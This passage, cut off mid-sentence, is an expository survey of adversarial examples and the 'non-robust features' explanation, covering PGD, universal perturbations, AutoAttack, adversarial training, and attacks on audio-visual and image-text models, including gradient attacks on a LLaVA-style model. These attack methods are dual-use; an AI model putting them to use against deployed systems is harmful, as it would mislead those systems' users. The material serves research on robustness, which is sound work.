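# Robust and non-robust features in models that combine several inputs

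## Adversarial perturbations, features and the ways models combine inputs

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, such as a photograph or sound recording, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. This change is called a perturbation. Researchers have made adversarial examples for image classifiers, speech recognisers and models that take several kinds of input at once, but they still disagree about why such examples exist.

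A feature is a function from the input to a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks, and a classifier combines many such numbers to predict a label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave an influential explanation of why adversarial perturbations work. They argued that image classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data, but whose link with the label a tiny perturbation can remove or reverse. On this account, an attack works because the model depends on a real pattern in the data that is easy to flip.

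Their experiments used classifiers that take a single image. A fused model makes one prediction from two or more modalities (kinds of input, such as sound, images or text), and it could be fragile for the same reason or a different one. Determining which reason applies depends on how attacks work and where the model combines its inputs.

### An image case and a sound case

The standard image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved every pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007 on the internal scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. This is the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, and a person can't see it. The classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

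Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a reason why small perturbations can have large effects. Suppose a model adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × m × n. No value moves by more than ε, but the shift in the total grows with the number of values, which is large for a photograph.

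In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten wrong transcriptions at random and found perturbations that made DeepSpeech output each one exactly. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music with no speech in it as a chosen phrase, though this took a somewhat louder perturbation.

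Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted speech attacks. They placed their own perturbations where louder sounds mask them, and these were effectively inaudible in a study with human listeners.

The speech attack was targeted, meaning that the attacker chose in advance which wrong answer the model would give. An untargeted attack, like the one on the panda, only has to make the model answer incorrectly.

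### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. It is only meaningful with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The two relevant norms are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

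If an attacker changes each of an input's 10,000 values by 0.01, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1. If the attacker instead changes only one value, by 1, the ℓ2 size is still 1, but the ℓ∞ size is 100 times larger. So a small ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value, but only slightly, while an ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values.

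Perturbation budgets cannot be compared directly across kinds of input. A common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used AudioSet, Google's collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips labelled with 527 types of sound event. They perturbed the spectrogram, a grid of 400 time steps by 64 frequency bands, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. That number alone does not show how the change would sound.

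### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this field are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It works on the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss. PGD leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise it, repeating three operations:

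1. Gradient: compute how fast the loss would rise or fall if each input value went up a little. The attacker needs the model's parameters for this.
2. Step: move the input a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every value moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2, the whole input moves a distance α along the gradient.
3. Projection: if the result has left the budget, bring it back to the nearest point inside.

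For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x(t), y) ) ]

where x(t) is the input after t rounds, y the correct label, L the loss and Π the projection. Say the budget is 8 brightness levels, the step is 2 and a pixel starts at 100. After four steps upward it stands at 108. If the gradient still points up, the fifth step takes it to 110 and the projection puts it back to 108.

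With a single full-size step, this becomes the fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon. A targeted attack instead takes steps that lower the loss for the chosen wrong label. Attackers often run the procedure several times, each from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points per example and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

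The procedure carries over to fused models with little change. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, write out three versions for a model of sound and video: perturb the sound and hold the video fixed, perturb the video and hold the sound fixed, or update both together. (Their formulas, like those of the 2020 AudioSet paper, have a minus sign before the step. Taken literally it would lower the loss, but the stated aim in both papers is to raise it.)

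### One perturbation for one input, or for all of them

PGD as described computes a new perturbation for each input, whereas a universal perturbation is a single one that the attacker adds to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through 10,000 images. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would alter the image's predicted label, then projected the sum back into the budget. The ℓ∞ budget was 10, compared with an ℓ∞ size of about 250 for a typical image. On images not used to build it, the perturbation changed the predicted label between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the network. Speech recognisers have the same weakness. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes an algorithm that finds a single sound that is very likely to cause a wrong transcription when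 added to any recording.

The 2020 AudioSet attack was also universal, using one audio perturbation trained on the whole training set. At an equal budget, a universal perturbation cannot do more damage than the best perturbation for each clip, because the attacker could use the universal one on every clip. A model's score under a universal attack may therefore overstate its robustness.

### Adversarial training, and how robustness claims fail

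Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's top answer is correct, and robust accuracy is the same share under attack.

The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current model and trains on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as a two-layer problem in which an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of every input, and the developer finds the parameters that give the lowest average loss on those perturbed inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On the features account, adversarial training discourages a model from using non-robust features because an attacker can change them to indicate a wrong label. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports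 that the extra computation is often five to ten times that of ordinary training.

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. If PGD finds no adversarial example, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many such misses to PGD's fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this rounding by accident, because multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant makes its probabilities more extreme without changing its predictions.

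Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an input as a failure for the model if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with non-random defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model, with a published figure of 31.4%, kept 89% accuracy against the PGD variant with the usual loss but 0% against the variant with the new one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did much better, at 44%.

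### Transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it is made against one model and also fools another. Attackers can use transfer when the target's parameters are secret, though these attacks are usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 64% against transferred attacks, compared with the 46% above. Transfer can still have a large effect. A universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one network changed the predicted label of more than half the images on each of five others.

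Ilyas and colleagues took the transfer of adversarial perturbations between models as support for the features account. Two models trained separately for the same task will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features in one should work on the other. If the perturbation instead exploited a quirk of a single trained model, there would be no such reason to expect it to transfer.

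### Where the inputs meet

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes the typical audio-visual classifier as a visual encoder, an audio encoder and a fusion layer. An encoder is a network that turns raw input into a more compact list of numbers. Designs differ in how much they process each input separately before combining them, and *UL-DD* (2025), a paper on detecting drowsy drivers, gives the usual definitions. Early fusion merges raw or basic features into one list before classification. Middle (or intermediate) fusion merges the higher-level features that each encoder extracts. Late fusion uses a separate classifier for each modality and combines their decisions, for example by a vote or an average.

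*Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024) points out that the modalities do not interact while a late-fusion system learns, so developers can train the parts on unpaired data. A system that just averages two scores cannot detect a pattern that exists only in the combination of inputs, such as a bark over a picture of a cat. Early and middle fusion can learn such patterns, which an attacker may then be able to exploit.

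The labels "early", "middle" and "late" are imprecise. For their 2020 comparison, Li and colleagues built one early, one late and two middle versions from the same parts. Even in the early version, the video passed through its own encoder before it was combined with the sound spectrogram, so only the sound was combined "early". One middle version added the video features to the sound features before the transformer blocks, which are layers that relate different moments of a clip to one another, and the other added them after.

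The usual score on AudioSet is mean average precision (mAP). It measures how consistently the model ranks clips that contain a given type of sound above clips that do not, averaged over all types. It suits clips with several labels, and an mAP of 0.4 does not mean that the model got 40% of clips right.

Two further designs combine images with text. CLIP, from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder that each produce a list of numbers in a shared space. It is trained on images paired with captions. Within each batch, the contrastive loss rewards a high similarity between an image and its own caption relative to the image's similarity to the other captions, and does the same for each caption against the images. To classify a picture, the user writes a short description of each class and picks the class whose description is most similar to the picture. The image and text are combined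 only in that final comparison. The similarity comes from multiplying the two lists together, so unlike an average of two separate scores, it depends on how well the image and text match.

In the other design, an image encoder supplies input to a language model. LLaVA, as Wang and colleagues describe it, converts the output of CLIP's image encoder into tokens of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text tokens as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time. An attacker can follow the gradient from the answer back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, and use it to search for an image that makes the next word wrong.

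### Three claims to test

Applied to fused models, the features account amounts to three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Non-robust features exist in multimodal data. Some pattern in the sound, the images, the text or their combination predicts the label, and an allowed perturbation can remove or reverse that link.
2. Fused models use those features. A pattern can be present in the data without a given model depending on it, for instance because another modality already settles the label.
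3. Those features explain why attacks on fused models succeed. A model might use non-robust features and still fail under attack for some other reason, such as a quirk of that one trained network.

Ilyas and colleagues noted that their findings do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability, even with single images. They cited adversarial examples, built by another researcher, that exploit no non-robust features. A successful attack on a fused model shows that the model is vulnerable but does not by itself establish any of the three claims.

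## The image experiments behind the account

Ilyas and colleagues tested the features account on single images by altering photographs to build two kinds of training dataset. If classifiers are fragile because they use non-robust features, ordinary training on a dataset without those features should produce a robust classifier. And if non-robust features predict the label, a dataset in which nothing else predicts it should still produce an accurate classifier.

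The split between robust and non-robust features came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper used an artificial dataset simple enough to work through by hand.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) sets up a task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first number equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign the rest of the time. Each of the other d numbers is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on η times the label, where η is small.

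With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak number is almost useless, because a shift of 0.03 is tiny compared with noise of size 1. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time. Using the first number alone gives only 95% accuracy, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely heavily on the weak numbers.

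Suppose an attacker can move every number by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the attacker moves all the weak numbers against the label, their average falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. The first number moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so a classifier that uses it alone is still 95% accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off on their data. A classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can score at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can score at most 76%. More training data would not remove the trade-off, which is a property of the distribution. For one common type of linear classifier (and a slightly larger η), they also proved that ordinary training leads to over 99% ordinary accuracy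 and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training leads to an accuracy of p on both measures.

The same argument gives a reason for transfer, since any two classifiers trained on samples from this distribution will both use the weak numbers.

This task is artificial, and real photographs might not resemble it. As a partial check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

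### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues turned this idea into general definitions. They use two labels, y = +1 or −1, and note that the framework extends easily to more. They shift and scale every feature f so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E is the average over the data distribution, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may add to the input x.

**A ρ-useful feature** satisfies, for some ρ > 0,

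E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so ρ measures how well the two agree on average. A feature that reliably disagrees with the label is just as informative, and flipping its sign makes it useful.

**A γ-robustly useful feature** is a useful feature that also satisfies, for some γ > 0,

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

"Inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. For each input, the attacker picks the perturbation that makes the feature agree least with the label, and the average is over those worst cases. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes this quantity as the feature's correlation with the label under attack.

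A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Read strictly, this definition means that the feature's average agreement with the label falls below zero under attack, so a feature that helps classify clean inputs becomes misleading on attacked ones.

In the artificial dataset above, the first number has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The average of the weak numbers, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of about 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under attack. So the non-robust feature is slightly more useful than the robust one when there is no attack.

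Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbation budget and norm. If the attacker could move each number by only 0.02, the average would keep a usefulness of about 0.32 and would count as robust. This dependence matters for models that take several inputs with different scales.

### Why ordinary training uses both kinds

In this framework a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total:

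C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

A deep network fits this description if its features are the outputs of its second-to-last layer, because the last layer combines those outputs linearly. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

L = −E[ y · ( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ) ]

Moving the average inside the sum gives

L = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ]

This loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, E[ y · f(x) ]. It does not depend on how the feature responds to small changes in the input. If a detector for furry ears and a detector for an invisible pixel pattern are equally useful, ordinary training does not favor the ear detector. The losses developers use in practice are more complicated, but they are also computed only on clean inputs.

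Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises features that the attacker can flip. The attacker has to use one perturbation against all the features at once, so robustness depends on whether their weighted combination withstands that perturbation.

### The robust dataset

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They treated whatever this network used as robust, and rebuilt every training image so that only those features would still predict its label. For CIFAR-10 the procedure was:

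1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image network, adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Call the output of its second-to-last layer g.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image x₀ at random, regardless of its label.
3. Starting from x₀, change the pixels by gradient descent to make the distance between g(x₀) and g(x) as small as possible. This took 1,000 steps.
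4. Save the resulting image with the label y, and repeat for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, unmodified test set.

The random starting image is meant to break the link between the label and every feature the robust network does not use. If x is a frog and x₀ is a truck, then after step 3 the image has the frog's values for every feature the network uses. It should still have the truck's values for the other features, and because x₀ was picked at random, those values don't help a learner predict the label "frog". This assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues state, that changing the pixels to match one set of features leaves the others unchanged.

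As a control, they ran the same procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. If the rebuilding process itself made models robust, for example by smoothing the images, the control would also produce a robust model. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
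| Adversarial, on original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 48% robust accuracy at the smaller budget, compared with under 5% for the same training on the original photographs. The control gave almost no robust accuracy. Both rebuilt datasets also worked when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to build them, so they were not just a way of copying one network's parameters into another.

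Robustness figures from 2019 warrant some caution, because AutoAttack did not yet exist and weak attacks were common. However, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with up to 2,500 steps, tried a second loss function, and searched over step sizes. Accuracy levelled off at about 48%, and the choice of attack changed it by no more than two percentage points.

The result is still well below the 82% that adversarial training reached directly. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. At the smaller budget, the new network had 77% robust accuracy on the rebuilt images it trained on, 62% on rebuilt versions of the test images and 48% on the real test images.

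Making the robust dataset also required adversarial training, because the filter network had to be trained that way first. The experiment therefore does not offer a way to get a robust model with less computation. But it does rule out the idea that ordinary training makes every classifier fragile whatever the data, because changing only the images produced some robustness with an ordinary architecture and training method.

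Images in the control dataset tend to look like the random starting image, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 88% of real test photographs correctly. This result fits the idea that ordinary networks can learn from patterns people don't see, which the second construction tests more directly.

### The mislabelled datasets

For the second construction, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier and did the following:

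1. Take a training image x with label y, and choose a target class t.
2. Run a targeted PGD attack, which changes x within a small ℓ2 budget until the ordinary classifier labels it t. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.5 and the attack took 100 steps.
3. Save the perturbed image with the label t.
4. Train a new network on the whole set in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test set with its correct labels.

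A budget of 0.5 is small. If the attack spread its change evenly over the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each would move by about two brightness levels out of 255. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" therefore still looks like a dog.

They chose the target class t in two ways. In the random-label dataset, t is a random class for each image. In the fixed-label dataset, t is the class that follows the image's original class in the list, so all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "frog".

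They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The new networks' accuracy on the clean, correctly labelled test images was:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks were trained on images whose labels look wrong to a person, yet they scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10.

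The models must have learned from the perturbations, because the visible content of the images was either unrelated to the assigned labels or pointed to other classes. They must also have learned something about real photographs, because the test images had no perturbations. When the attack altered a photograph of a dog to make a model classify it as "cat", it added something that also appears in ordinary photographs of cats.

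Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain this by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, a classifier is too sensitive to a feature unrelated to the labels of natural images, and attacks nudge that feature. A new network trained on the attacked images would learn to use the feature and then fail on the real test set. In the second, attacks flip features that do help to classify natural images, so the new network should succeed. The observed accuracies fit the second world.

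Two details make the result more convincing. First, the researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate by grid search, which could have fitted the networks to the CIFAR-10 test set, so they also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected later. Accuracy there was 55% for the random-label dataset and 44% for the fixed-label one. Second, they reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at the point in training where it was highest. They had no sound way to choose that point, because held-out images from a mislabelled dataset have the same misleading labels.

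### Why the fixed rule is the harder test

One weakness of the random-label result is that a new network might learn from small changes in robust features. These features are hard to flip, but an attack can still move them a little.

Engstrom and colleagues give an example with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can change it by only 0.1, it is clearly robust. When the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label in every image, which creates a small positive correlation. From this, a new network could learn that high values mean "cat", which is true of real photographs. It would then do well on the test set without using any non-robust feature, an effect researchers call robust feature leakage.

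The fixed rule removes this possibility. If it relabels every dog as "cat" and every cat as "dog", the feature starts at −1 for every image labelled "cat". The attack can raise it to −0.9 at most, so a network that relies on this feature will still learn that low values mean "cat", which is the wrong way round for real photographs.

With the fixed-label dataset, the two kinds of feature predict the same label on the training images but different labels on real photographs. During training, a network can learn to predict the label "cat" from the visible shape of a dog or from the invisible cat pattern that the attack added. When shown a real photograph of a dog, a network that learned from shapes will answer "cat", while one that learned from the invisible patterns will answer "dog".

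Ilyas and colleagues measured how often each happened on CIFAR-10. The network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images, the class that the fixed rule would assign for 16.2%, and some other class for the remaining 40% or so. The invisible patterns therefore influenced the network more than the visible shapes did, though the shapes had some effect. The conflict between the two probably explains part of the drop in accuracy from 63.3% with random labels.

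They also rebuilt both mislabelled datasets using an adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one. This network mostly ignores non-robust features and small perturbations rarely change its answer, so the attacks did not add strong non-robust patterns to the images. A new network trained on the fixed-rule data gave the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the rule's class for 65.5%. It had learned from the shapes, as the account predicts. With random labels, the new network scored 25.2%, which is above chance and suggests that some leakage occurs.

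The fixed-label result also addresses a gap in the definitions. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can meet the formal definition of "useful and non-robust" without being what they have in mind. For example, the sum of a robust ear detector and a fragile quantity unrelated to the label is useful because of the ears and easy to flip because of the fragile part. If attacks worked only by flipping such fragile parts, the ears would remain in the fixed-label images with the wrong label, and a network trained on them would learn the wrong association and fail on the test set. The trained networks did generalise, so some of the patterns the attacks flipped must be useful in themselves.

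For single images, this is good evidence for the first two claims at the end of the previous section. The patterns exist in the data, and the ordinary classifier responds to them, since the attack followed that classifier's gradient. It partly supports the third claim, because standard PGD perturbations contained useful features, but it does not measure what share of successful attacks would disappear without those features.

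### Transfer across five architectures

The account also predicts which architectures adversarial examples will transfer to. Network architectures probably differ in which non-robust features they learn. One that learns the same non-robust features as a ResNet-50 should be easier to fool with adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50. It should also learn more from a mislabelled dataset built with a ResNet-50, because the useful information in that dataset consists of those features.

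Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label dataset and recorded each one's accuracy on the clean test set. They also trained each architecture on the original data and recorded how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the fixed-label dataset were also fooled more often. The pattern held when they counted only cases where the attacked network gave the attacker's chosen class, a stricter test than counting any wrong answer.

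Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and new classifiers trained on them could not learn anything useful. Engstrom and colleagues added this outside dataset to their plot as a sixth point and report that it falls on the same trend line.

The plot has only five or six points and shows a correlation. Architectures that share non-robust features may also be similar in many other ways, and the plot can't separate the effects of these similarities. But quirks of the original ResNet-50 alone probably don't explain why transfer and learning rise together.

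### Data geometry and the attacker's norm

The photograph experiments show that non-robust features exist, but they do not explain precisely what makes a feature non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues studied that question in a simple mathematical model with two classes, each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. One cloud is centred at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The classifier estimates μ and Σ from the data and predicts the label of a point x from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

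The inverse Σ⁻¹ makes this classifier vulnerable. It gives a large weight to directions in which the points vary little, because even a small difference between the classes is reliable there.

In an example with two input coordinates, the class centres are at 3 and −3 on the first, with a standard deviation of 1, and at 0.3 and −0.3 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The coordinates separate the classes equally well because each centre lies three standard deviations from zero. The classifier's weight on each coordinate is the positive class's centre divided by the variance, so the weights are 3 and 30. At the centre of the positive class, each coordinate adds 9 to the score, for a total of 18.

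An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 can move the first coordinate from 3 to 2.4, which lowers the score by 1.8. Using the same budget on the second coordinate moves it from 0.3 to −0.3, which lowers the score by 18 and leaves the point on the boundary between the classes. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature. A change of 0.6 has the same ℓ2 size along either coordinate, but it is 0.6 standard deviations of the data along the first and 6 along the second.

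The main theorem makes this mismatch precise. It considers an attacker who pays a price, set by a constant C, for making the perturbation larger. The attack then raises the classifier's loss by

tr[ ( I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d

where d is the number of input values, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. When Σ is diagonal, with variance σᵢ in direction i, this is the sum of (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² over all directions, minus d. A direction with a small variance makes its term large. With two directions, C = 4 and a total variance of 2, the increase in loss is about 1.56 if both variances are 1, and 3.44 if they are 1.5 and 0.5.

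For a given total variance, the increase in loss is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. The natural distance for the data (the Mahalanobis distance, measured in standard deviations) then matches the ℓ2 norm up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns likelihood loss, not the error rate, so it explains where vulnerability comes from but doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed.

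A second theorem describes what adversarial training does in this model, for small enough budgets. The estimated centres stay the same, but the classifier ends up with a different covariance:

Σ_robust = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

The number λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns the true Σ. A larger budget gives the identity matrix more influence, so the classifier acts as if the narrow directions were wider than they are. In the two-coordinate example, setting 1/λ to 0.1 cuts the weight on the second coordinate from 30 to about 2.2, while the weight on the first falls only from 3 to about 2.5. The classifier mostly stops using the second coordinate, even though that coordinate is accurate on clean data.

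Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works like a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data. By choosing a norm, the developer assumes that certain changes to the input should not matter, and training then discourages the model from using features that conflict with that assumption.

A third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible class centres, the gradient of the robust classifier lines up better with the direction from one centre to the other. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar in real networks. When they drew the gradient of the loss as an image, it looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible parts of the object. When they allowed much larger perturbations than in training, adversarial examples for the robust networks often looked like real members of another class.

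The two papers differ on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, it always does. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and fragile because it also uses a non-robust feature.

### What the authors do not claim

Engstrom and colleagues hold that only some adversarial examples come from useful features, although the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that all of them do. They conclude that removing a model's bugs will not make it robust. They accept Nakkiran's non-transferring examples as real bugs, and add that a model can become vulnerable by overfitting a limited training set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as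 blind spots of one set of model weights.

They also do not claim that the dataset is the only cause. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a given model never learns, and Engstrom and colleagues suggest that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these features. The original experiments used supervised image classifiers, which train on labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether the same features remain useful under other kinds of training.

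## Later tests of the account on images, and rival explanations

Later work on images has mostly supported the claim that ordinary photographs contain useful non-robust features. It has given less support to the claim that these features explain why attacks succeed. Some adversarial examples contain no such feature, the share that do contain one depends on the perturbation budget, and the features a network uses seem to depend on its training objective.

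### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal Distill, collects six comments on the original paper, with replies. Nakkiran's comment, on adversarial examples that do not transfer, narrowed the account most.

Nakkiran reasoned that the gradient PGD follows has two parts. One part adds something typical of the target class. If the target is "plane", for example, the attack may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The other part exploits the particular network under attack. To isolate the second part, Nakkiran trained a target network f and ten other ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting parameters. Each step of the attack then lowered the sum

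L(f, x, target class) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten networks giving the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class in the list. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5.

| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 |
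|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network trained on the examples gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| It gives the class the fixed rule would assign | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the target network almost every time, but a network trained on the resulting images correctly classified only 2.5% of test images. That is below the 10% expected from guessing because the network had learned to match visible shapes with the shifted labels. An attack can therefore succeed without adding any pattern that helps classify real photographs, so a high success rate alone does not show that it used non-robust features.

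Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network in their fixed-label experiment relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible shapes. Nakkiran's figures suggest that this is not always the case. With ordinary PGD under the ℓ∞ budget, the network followed the shapes more often (40.4%) than the invisible patterns (23.7%).

### Fragile networks on robust data

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile directions. Each image is all white (every pixel at 1) or all black (every pixel at −1), plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can tell white from black even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9.

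Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same kind of network was still robust after a single pass through the training data. Fitting the wrong labels probably removed this robustness because a wrongly labelled white image is very close to correctly labelled ones, so a network that fits both has to change its answer over a very short distance.

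On this dataset, cleaner labels or earlier stopping should restore robustness, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that ordinary networks become vulnerable on it only with label noise or overfitting. If the features account is right, these remedies will not be enough on photographs, because non-robust features would still help a well-fitted network.

Nakkiran did not use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature for this argument because he considers the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same values on all the real data and the opposite values at points a tiny distance away. That function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains such features by definition. The claim that a dataset contains non-robust features is informative only if it concerns functions that networks learn, and which functions they learn depends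 on the network as well as the data.

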